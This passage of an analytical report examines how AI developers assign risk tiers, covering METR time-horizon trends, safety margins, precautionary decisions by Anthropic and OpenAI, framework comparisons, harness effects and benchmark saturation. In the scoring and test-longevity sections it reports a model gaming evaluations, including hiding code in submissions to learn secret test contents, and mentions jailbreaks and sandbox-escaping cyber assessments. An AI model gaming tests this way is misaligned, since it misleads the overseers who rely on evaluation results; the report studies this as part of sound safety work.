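All three doubling times have support. Seven months is the long-run average since 2019. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days, or between four and five months, for the first part of 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the doubling time might already have fallen to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) published the shortest estimate, 89 days for models released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) already takes up a sizable share of compute spending and has less room to grow quickly.

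Part of the faster rate came from a change in the test. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. In March 2026 METR also corrected a calculation error that had affected the measurements.

The way METR timed people seems to matter less for the rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain. If the people METR timed were, as a group, faster or slower than typical experts by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

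For the developer with a two-hour model, an error of that size matters about as much as the choice of doubling time:

| Doubling time | True horizon is 2 hours | True horizon is 4.6 hours | True horizon is 52 minutes | Tier requires 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 2 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 3 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 6 months | 22 months | 30 months |

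The last column assumes a 50% horizon of two hours and a tier that starts when a model can do eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and the table uses a factor of five. So a developer could honestly project reaching the tier in anywhere from 2 to 30 months, depending on how it interprets the threshold and the data.

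Doubling the time horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted partly to models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes could give too early a date for reaching an eight-hour threshold.

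#### Which trend fits which danger

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the whole approach exaggerates what models can do. He compares the trend with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier. The horizons there were far shorter, and OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is a short period, and one company's internal tasks may be unusual, but the data come from real work of a kind the benchmark lacks.

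METR's own results suggest a similar gap. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

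The right trend therefore depends on the danger. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, so hacking resembles the automatically scored tasks on which models have improved fastest. For a cyber tier, it is sensible to assume a short doubling time. Choosing a research direction is harder to score, so Naam's slower rates deserve more weight there. Neither trend is much use for biology. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but it expects the horizons themselves to differ between fields by several orders of magnitude.

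### A threshold met in advance

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had already met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of research progress. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to a stock-market filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day before, Anthropic had published its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, and concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

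It makes sense to let developers assign a tier from projections because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research that produced it is over. A company that waited for them would tighten its safeguards too late. The projection also had to go only slightly beyond the measured speedup. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate of the speedup in benchmark scores since October 2025 as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a factor of 2 is well inside it.

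METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned against that view. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR later concluded that the company had already crossed it. Outsiders can debate the 1.9 figure but not the projection. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing forecasts for future models, and Zinner notes that the filing does not identify those models or give the speedup Anthropic expects from them.

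### Sizing a safety margin

New software can greatly increase a model's measured ability after its developer has tested it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple harness, and 62.2% with the best public harness known to use the same model. If a tier had started at 50%, a developer using the simple harness would have placed the model in the lower tier, 17 points below the threshold, but the model would have exceeded the threshold with the public harness.

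A safety margin has to cover gains of this kind as well as errors in the test. Suppose again that a tier starts at a horizon of eight hours. The developer thinks its test might understate the model's horizon by a factor of 1.5, and it expects that new tools could double the horizon before the next test. The horizon could then reach three times the measured value (1.5 × 2). To be safe, the developer should treat any model with a measured horizon above 2 hours 40 minutes (8 ÷ 3 hours) as already in the higher tier. It could reduce the factor of 1.5 through better elicitation and the factor of 2 through more frequent testing.

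If the margin also has to cover successor models, the developer can base the allowance for growth on the trend. Over six months, horizons would grow 4-fold with a doubling time of three months, 2.8-fold with four months and 1.8-fold with seven. A developer that tests every six months would therefore need an allowance more than twice as large under the fastest trend as under the slowest.

Caputo and colleagues propose matching the margin to the possible measurement error in each area of risk, so areas with better tests can have smaller margins. Their margins widen at higher tiers because the harm would be greater and safeguards can fail, and developers need stronger evidence to shrink them there. For example, the earlier benchmark with 40 tasks and a 50% cutoff had a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If society accepts a 5% chance that a model exactly at the cutoff is placed in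 the lower tier, the developer should act at a score of about 37%. If it accepts only a 0.1% chance because the higher tier covers much worse harm, the developer should act at about 25%.

The argument for wider margins is weakened by the fact that the highest tiers also have the most burdensome safeguards. A false alarm at a high tier might stop a company's development for months, while one at a lower tier might only add some monitoring. Wider margins make sense if the harm grows faster than the burden of preventing it. That is very likely true of weapons that could kill millions, but it does not follow from the order of the tiers alone. A more practical reason for wide margins at the top is that measurement gets worse there. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

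Google sets an "alert threshold" below its critical capability level to decide when to start preparing. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in spring 2025. Google thought a revised version might reach the critical level within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. This approach is less burdensome than moving the model into the higher tier immediately, but it only works if the safeguards take less time to build than the next model.

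### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Sometimes a developer has finished its tests and still does not know whether a model belongs in the higher tier. Precautionary classification means placing it there because the evidence cannot rule that out. As a decision rule, the developer should do this when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*

where *p* is the probability that the danger is present, *C* is the cost of the safeguards and *L* is the loss they would avert if it is. If the safeguards cost 20 and would avert a loss of 200, in any unit of money, the developer should act whenever the probability is above 20/200, or 10%. It would therefore act on a probability of 15%, even though the model is most likely safe.

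*L* is the loss that the safeguards would prevent, which is usually less than the whole loss. If the danger would cause 400 in damage and the safeguards would prevent half of it, *L* is 200. *L* also has to include losses to the public, or a company would set the threshold for action far too high. *C* includes delay and staff time as well as money. Mathur reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety work while it delayed its next model, in addition to the dozens it had already moved.

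The rule is very sensitive to *L*, which is often the number people know least about. If the loss averted were 2,000 instead of 200, the developer should act at a probability of 1%. For a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, the threshold could be so low that almost any capable model would exceed it, and nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. A developer that follows the rule therefore needs some way to keep small, poorly founded probabilities from determining every decision. For example, if a cheap further test could settle the matter, the developer can put the safeguards in place, run the test and remove the safeguards if the model passes.

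"Cannot rule out" is therefore an incomplete reason. Read literally, it covers any probability above zero, so it would apply to every model. The phrase is useful only when the developer also explains what has changed since the previous model, for which it could rule out the danger.

### Four decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which has stricter protections against theft of the model's weights and against "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of request. The company had clearly ruled out the need for this level of protection for earlier models, but could no longer do so because the model's knowledge of dangerous weapons had continued to improve. The decision also rested on test results, and Newman and colleagues quote the company's finding of "substantially increased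 risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". It was a matter of judgement whether help with some parts would be enough for a novice to complete the whole process.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer on a person's behalf. As a precaution, it treated the system as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had already projected that its models would reach this tier. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company saw its models approaching the High threshold in June 2025 and set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and help from outside experts.

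GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again said that it lacked definitive evidence and could not rule the capability out. In these first three cases, outsiders cannot tell from the decision alone whether the developer thought the probability that the model had the capability was 5% or 60%.

GPT-6 Astra went from a precautionary tier to a confirmed one in less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unfinished model was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for risky actions.

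OpenAI also kept testing Astra, and by 1 September it had concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

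This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for its earlier precautionary decisions, but the decision still required judgement. A model can meet the Critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The published examples cover one browser, one operating system, and a benchmark of flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI had to infer that a model able to do this could do the same to many other systems. That inference is reasonable, since waiting for Astra to break into many critical systems would have defeated the purpose of having a tier. Still, another company could have kept the model at High based on the same results.

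## Whether different developers' models are rated alike

Two developers will assign equally capable models to the same tier only if they set the threshold at the same level, test in the same way and require equally strong evidence. The wording of the thresholds is easiest to compare, and it is most similar across developers in biology.

### One danger, two wordings

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the same danger with its High and Critical tiers.

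| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold: who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Novices with a basic technical background |
| Lower threshold: what they can do | Make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and deploy it | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Higher threshold: who gets help | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | An expert, or nobody if the model runs the whole process |
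| Higher threshold: what they can do | Design and deploy a novel weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model make a regulated or novel biological one |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds nearly match. A model that could guide a science graduate through making and releasing a known dangerous pathogen would cross both. A model that helped make the pathogen but not release it would be rated High under OpenAI's framework but might stay below Anthropic's threshold, which concerns helping people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon.

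The higher thresholds differ more. Suppose a model connected to laboratory equipment could make a known, regulated pathogen with no human involved. OpenAI would have to rate the model Critical. Anthropic's higher threshold covers only novel weapons, so the model would cross only Anthropic's lower threshold.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how many people a model has to help to reach a given risk tier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the website AI Lab Watch, objects that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Among a million people with the right background, that would be 100 potential attackers or a million. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is equally open to interpretation.

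Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made matching precautionary decisions about biological risk in 2025. This is the best evidence that developers' tiers can agree without a common test, but it is fairly weak because models of quite different ability could meet the standard of "cannot rule out".

Developers agree less outside biology. Anthropic's other two thresholds cover misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, so GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical in cybersecurity, would have no cyber tier at Anthropic. Anthropic could still restrict such a model, but no cyber threshold would require it to.

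Anthropic and OpenAI both have numerical thresholds for AI research, but the numbers are far apart. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation is a plausible cause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of OpenAI's, which is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms would normally produce a 9-fold gain in a year. Twice that pace would produce a gain of 9<sup>2</sup>, or 81-fold, and five times the pace would produce 9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59,000-fold. A company whose rate of progress had tripled would be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of this OpenAI threshold.

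#### Thresholds that move

Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the May version revised the threshold for novel weapons (Anthropic, 2026). In August, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company dropped them from the final version in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. An outsider comparing two models' tiers therefore needs to know which version of its policy each developer was using.

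A threshold can also depend on what competitors have released. In the version of Meta's framework that Stelling and colleagues studied, the commitment to stop development applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If two equally capable models came out a month apart, the commitment could apply only to the first. Anthropic and OpenAI had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing, so two models in the same tier could have different safeguards because one developer had a less careful competitor.

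### Three comparisons of the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. The team looked only at the frameworks, not at reports on particular models or at what companies did internally.

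Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the gap between typical scores and 100% therefore comes from practices that no company had yet adopted.

Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on quantified capability thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift counts as meaningful. No developer scored above 10% on measurable targets for deployment safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a model's refusals.

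Some developers specified how much harm they had in mind. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI set a much lower threshold for misuse, at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no company combined severity with probability to say how much risk it would accept. Two developers could therefore estimate the same chance of a model causing a disaster but differ on whether that chance was too high.

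The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, including several that Stelling and colleagues left out. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, using evidence available by 3 June. The panel again found that thresholds were rarely quantitative. Four of the companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had not published a framework, so their models had no published tier under a company framework, however capable they were.

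Five companies appear in both assessments:

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues: overall | Stelling and colleagues: risk analysis and thresholds | Future of Life Institute: safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D |

The comparison is imperfect because some of the frameworks changed between the two assessments. Anthropic's score, for example, is for its 2025 policy. The assessments also differ on whether Meta or Google DeepMind has the better framework. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than written commitments, had a much larger gap, scoring Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. Evidently, people who rate frameworks are also inconsistent with one another, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree with their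 scores.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five frameworks with international standards for risk management but does not score them. It recommends tying thresholds to the severity and likelihood of harm, and making tiers consistent enough to compare. Consistency matters within a single company as well as between companies. If High in cybersecurity is not as dangerous as High in biology, a company that applies equally strict safeguards to both is being too careful in one area or too lax in the other.

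SaferAI awards points for quantified thresholds, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, by Ziosi and colleagues, asks only that developers explain why they use a qualitative or quantitative approach. The three studies are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, although its own panel did the grading, and *Safety Frameworks and Standards* has three authors who work at SaferAI.

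Numerical thresholds would make tiers more consistent, but only if developers chose the same numbers. The twofold and fivefold thresholds for AI research show how much they can differ. Outsiders can at least see that difference, which is much harder when both companies write "significant". Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment existed, not whether it was a good one, so a framework can also score highly for a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

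Anthropic says it avoids numbers because AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, but concedes that they may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Its own experience suggests that this is a serious problem. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". With assessments this subjective, it has little reason to expect a competitor to reach the same judgement.

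### One model, several scores

Even if two developers agreed on a threshold and a benchmark, they could get very different scores from the same model by using different harnesses. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the information the model keeps in view during a long task.

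No risk tier depends on ARC-AGI-3, but a gap of 37 points on a cyber or biology benchmark could easily move a model across a threshold. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The higher figure is usually more relevant for judging danger, since a determined attacker would use the best tools available.

The two harnesses reflect different ideas of equal treatment. One is to give every model the same tools, and the other is to put equal effort into getting the best performance from each. Suppose a rival model scored 70% with the standard harness and 80% with tools its own developer built. It would rank above Astra under the first approach and far below it under the second. Equal effort is closer to what a safety test should measure, but it is much harder to check than using the same tools, and it is hard to define when one developer has spent a year on its harness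 and another a week.

The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. For example, if a model succeeds honestly in 40 of 100 attempts at a task, fails in 30 and cheats in 30, its success rate is 40% when cheating counts as failure, 57% when the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 70% when cheating counts as success. The task would therefore be beyond the model's 50% time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

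All three of METR's figures are above the eight-hour cutoff in its example framework, so the choice of how to score cheating would not have changed the tier there, but it would have with a 40-hour cutoff. METR did not consider the figures robust, and the two larger ones are far beyond its 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. Counting cheating as failure gives a better idea of how much honest work the model can do. But finding an unexpected flaw in a test is a skill that matters for hacking, and an evaluator who scores it as a failure could miss that skill.

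To get consistent scores, developers would have to agree on at least the task version, the harness, the number of attempts, the compute budget, how to treat cheating, and whether to test the model with its refusals switched off. Their policies are far from such agreement. METR found that only seven of twelve safety policies covered elicitation at all. Stelling and colleagues scored developers on whether they justified their elicitation methods as thorough enough, and gave OpenAI 90% and five other companies 0%.

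Results can also be inconsistent within a single company. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its recent evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Even so, an outsider comparing those scores with a competitor's would have been comparing results from different tests.

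### For and against a common test

The main argument for a common test is that equally capable models would get similar scores no matter who built them. Developers would also have less room to choose a flattering harness, and small companies would not have to design their own evaluations. Concordia AI's index already shows that one organization can score many developers' models on the same benchmarks. The case for a common test is stronger now that laws in the EU and California refer to developers' frameworks, because companies with similar legal duties could otherwise meet very different standards.

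Anthropic supports part of this idea. It thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is adequate. It also wants countries to harmonize their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. Developers would then have a common judge, who would not necessarily apply the same test to each of them. A good judge could allow for differences between models that a fixed test would miss, but two judges, or the same judge a year later, might reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

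#### When everyone makes the same mistake

A shared test can be wrong about every model at once. For example, three developers might have equally dangerous models and use tests that each have a 20% chance of missing the danger. If they all use the same test, and its flaw affects all the models in the same way, there is a 20% chance that it misses the danger in all three. If they use separate tests with unrelated flaws, the chance of missing all three falls to 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%.

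Separate tests also raise the chance that at least one dangerous model escapes notice, to 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 49%, compared with 20% for the common test. They are therefore better if one developer's alarm leads the others to recheck their own models, but worse if each developer acts only on its own result, since a single badly protected model may be enough for a disaster. Real tests fall between separate and common, because developers share many public benchmarks and their flaws.

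A sensible compromise would be to require a common test and let each developer add its own. The tier would depend on whichever result showed the greatest danger, so a developer's own tests could raise a model's tier but not lower it. However, developers who test more thoroughly would have models in higher tiers more often, so some might run only the common test unless an outsider also tested their models with the best tools available.

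#### Different access, different safeguards

The other objection is that equally capable models may not be equally dangerous. A uniform capability test would give the same score to a model available only to a company's own staff and one that anyone can download. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company judges its protections against both a model's capabilities and its access. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and isolating the model, with no live internet access. Once the model has wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important.

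This is a good reason not to let a test score alone determine the safeguards, but a weak argument against using the same test. Developers could measure capability in the same way and then judge separately whether the safeguards are adequate for the planned access. Two equally capable models would be in the same capability tier, and the one available to fewer people might need fewer restrictions. A single combined rating, like a composite risk index, would hide whether a model was weak or merely well guarded.

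### Making projections comparable

A common test cannot measure a model that does not exist yet, but developers could make their projections easier to compare by standardizing the question, the date, the form of the probability and the main assumptions.

The forecast question needs to be specific enough that people who disagree about the forecast would later agree on whether it came true. "Will our next model be dangerous in cybersecurity?" is too vague. A better question is whether any model the company has trained by 30 June 2027 will solve, within a stated computing budget, at least half of a fixed set of hacking tasks that take experts eight hours. The question should also specify the harness and how to score cheating, or the forecast will have the same problem as the benchmark.

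Forecasts need a deadline because almost any capability becomes likely over a long enough period. Anthropic's threshold for AI research counts an expected doubling but does not specify how soon the doubling must be expected to happen. Without a common deadline, one developer might count only what it expects within six months, while another looks ahead two years. Forecasts should also be dated, since one made before a surprising result is not comparable with one made after it.

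Developers could give the probability of a danger as a percentage instead of writing that it is "plausible" or that they "cannot rule it out". Percentages would show how far apart two such judgements are, and a regulator could set one probability at which every developer has to act. The estimates would still rest on the same evidence, and for very unlikely disasters giving a range would be more honest than giving a single figure.

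Assumptions are the hardest part to standardize because developers have good reasons to disagree about them. Each developer could publish two forecasts, one using its own assumptions and one using a shared set. Suppose two developers each have a model with a one-hour time horizon, and the next tier starts at eight hours, three doublings away. One assumes that horizons double every three months and expects to reach the tier in 9 months. The other assumes seven months and expects it to take 21. With a shared doubling time of four months, both would forecast 12 months. This would show that they disagree about the speed of progress, not about their current models, and a regulator could apply one doubling time to both.

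Developers' forecasts would still differ under shared assumptions, because developers have private information about the computing power they plan to use and the methods they are trying. Excluding this information would make the forecasts more alike but less informative. A developer that knows its next model will be unusually capable should say so in its forecast, even if the shared assumptions imply a later date.

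## How fast test results go out of date, and how far forecasts miss

A test result can go out of date because people find new ways to use the model, models become too good for the test, or the developer builds a new model. All three are reasons to test again, but only the first changes how dangerous the tested model is.

Suppose a model solves 45% of a set of hacking tasks in January. In March someone publishes a better harness, and the same model now solves 60%. Its weights haven't changed, but an attacker can do more with it, so it may belong in a higher tier. In June another company's model solves 99% of the tasks, and the benchmark is now saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. In August the first model's developer releases a successor. Neither the saturation nor the successor makes the January model more capable. The successor might even make it less of a worry, since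 attackers would probably switch.

Test results go out of date in different ways, and each needs a different remedy. A developer has to retest an old model when better tools appear, find harder tasks when a benchmark saturates, and test a successor from scratch. If it tests only when it's releasing something new, it won't notice that better tools have made an old model more dangerous.

Sometimes a late test shows that a model had an ability all along. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a paper from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, compares models with expert virologists on practical laboratory problems. The experts averaged 22.1% on questions that matched their own specialties. The first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. The results also include OpenAI's o3, released 14 months later, so Gemini's score appeared more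 than a year after the model did. Any tier that depended on this ability would have been wrong until then.

### How far the frontier moves while a result ages

When a developer uses an old result as a guide to a new model, the likely error depends on the age of the result and the pace of progress. If capability doubles every *D* months, then in *L* months the frontier moves by a factor of

2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>

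With time horizon as the measure of capability and the doubling times discussed earlier, the factors are:

| Age of the result (*L*) | *D* = 3 months | *D* = 4 months | *D* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 16 | 8.0 | 3.3 |

A frontier test result from six months ago comes from a model with about a third of today's best time horizon if the doubling time *D* is four months, and a little over half if *D* is seven months.

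New models now arrive much more often than every six months. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. That was only eleven weeks after it had concluded that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Over that time, the frontier would move by a factor of about 1.5 with a four-month doubling time and 1.3 with a seven-month one. By OpenAI's measurements, the new model was 5.2 percentage points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The formula leaves out this fall in cost, which could change a tier by itself. METR's example cyber threshold includes cost, so a capable but expensive model could cross it just by getting cheaper.

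The formula also treats every doubling of the time a task takes a human as equally hard, which is roughly right for today's frontier models. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of that time, except for a plateau between 2 and 30 minutes, which frontier models passed long ago.

A constant doubling time is harder to defend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR measured progress on an index of benchmarks, not time horizons. But if horizon growth sped up by the same factor, a seven-month doubling time would fall to between 5.4 and 2.3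 months, and horizons would grow 2.2-fold to 5.9-fold in six months instead of 1.8-fold. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the following 12 months, though it had changed its mind several times during the study and had little confidence in that conclusion.

Outsiders are further behind because the company has not yet released its newest models. Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.7 in its safety report on the model Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Public models can also go unmeasured for a while because METR has limited staff and skips some releases.

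### How long tests last

AI models nearly solved FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, within 14 months of its release. The best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems at launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The problems had changed slightly between the two scores, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to get right, the best launch score on the others would have been only about 9%.

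Models are also saturating easier tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers 37 benchmarks that models answer without writing out their reasoning. It reports that Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had saturated four.

A saturated benchmark is still useful for some tiers. If the cutoff is 50%, a model that scores 98% is clearly past it, but the score doesn't show how close the model is to the next tier. Similarly, the 16-hour limit on METR's older tasks was no problem for a tier that starts at eight hours, but it would have made the tasks nearly useless for one that starts at 40 hours.

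Measurements become less reliable well before a model solves every task. If only five tasks in a set take people longer than 16 hours, one extra success raises a model's success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points, and its estimated time horizon then depends heavily on how the evaluator fits a curve to so few results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports this effect. When METR fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, but those of older models changed less.

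Cheating also makes models difficult to test, because a harder task does not help if the model can still access the answer. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained.

Longer tasks keep a test useful for a time. If the longest usable tasks are *K* times as long as the best model's horizon, and the horizon doubles every *D* months, the test lasts about *D* × log<sub>2</sub>*K* months. METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, if the horizon starts at 40 hours, tasks of up to 160 hours would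 last two doublings, or about seven months.

Timing people on month-long tasks is slow. If three people each attempted 20 tasks of 160 hours, they would need 9,600 hours in total, nearly five years of full-time work for one person. Even if all the attempts ran in parallel, they would take a month. Evaluators can save time by estimating how long a task would take, as METR did for its longest ones, but then the scale of task lengths is partly a forecast.

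Changing the tasks also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. When METR moved to a larger task set in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), some of the others were no longer public and some would have needed major changes to their harness.

Tests of real work and judgement have lasted better so far. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's update included a task that involved scoring philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people. But people have to judge the results of such tests, which takes time and introduces disagreement. Designers of tiering schemes who want tests to last may have to accept scores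 that are harder to reproduce.

### When forecasters were too slow

Test results go out of date quickly, but forecasts are not clearly a better guide. Outside forecasters have a mixed record, and some of their worst misses concern the abilities that matter for risk tiers.

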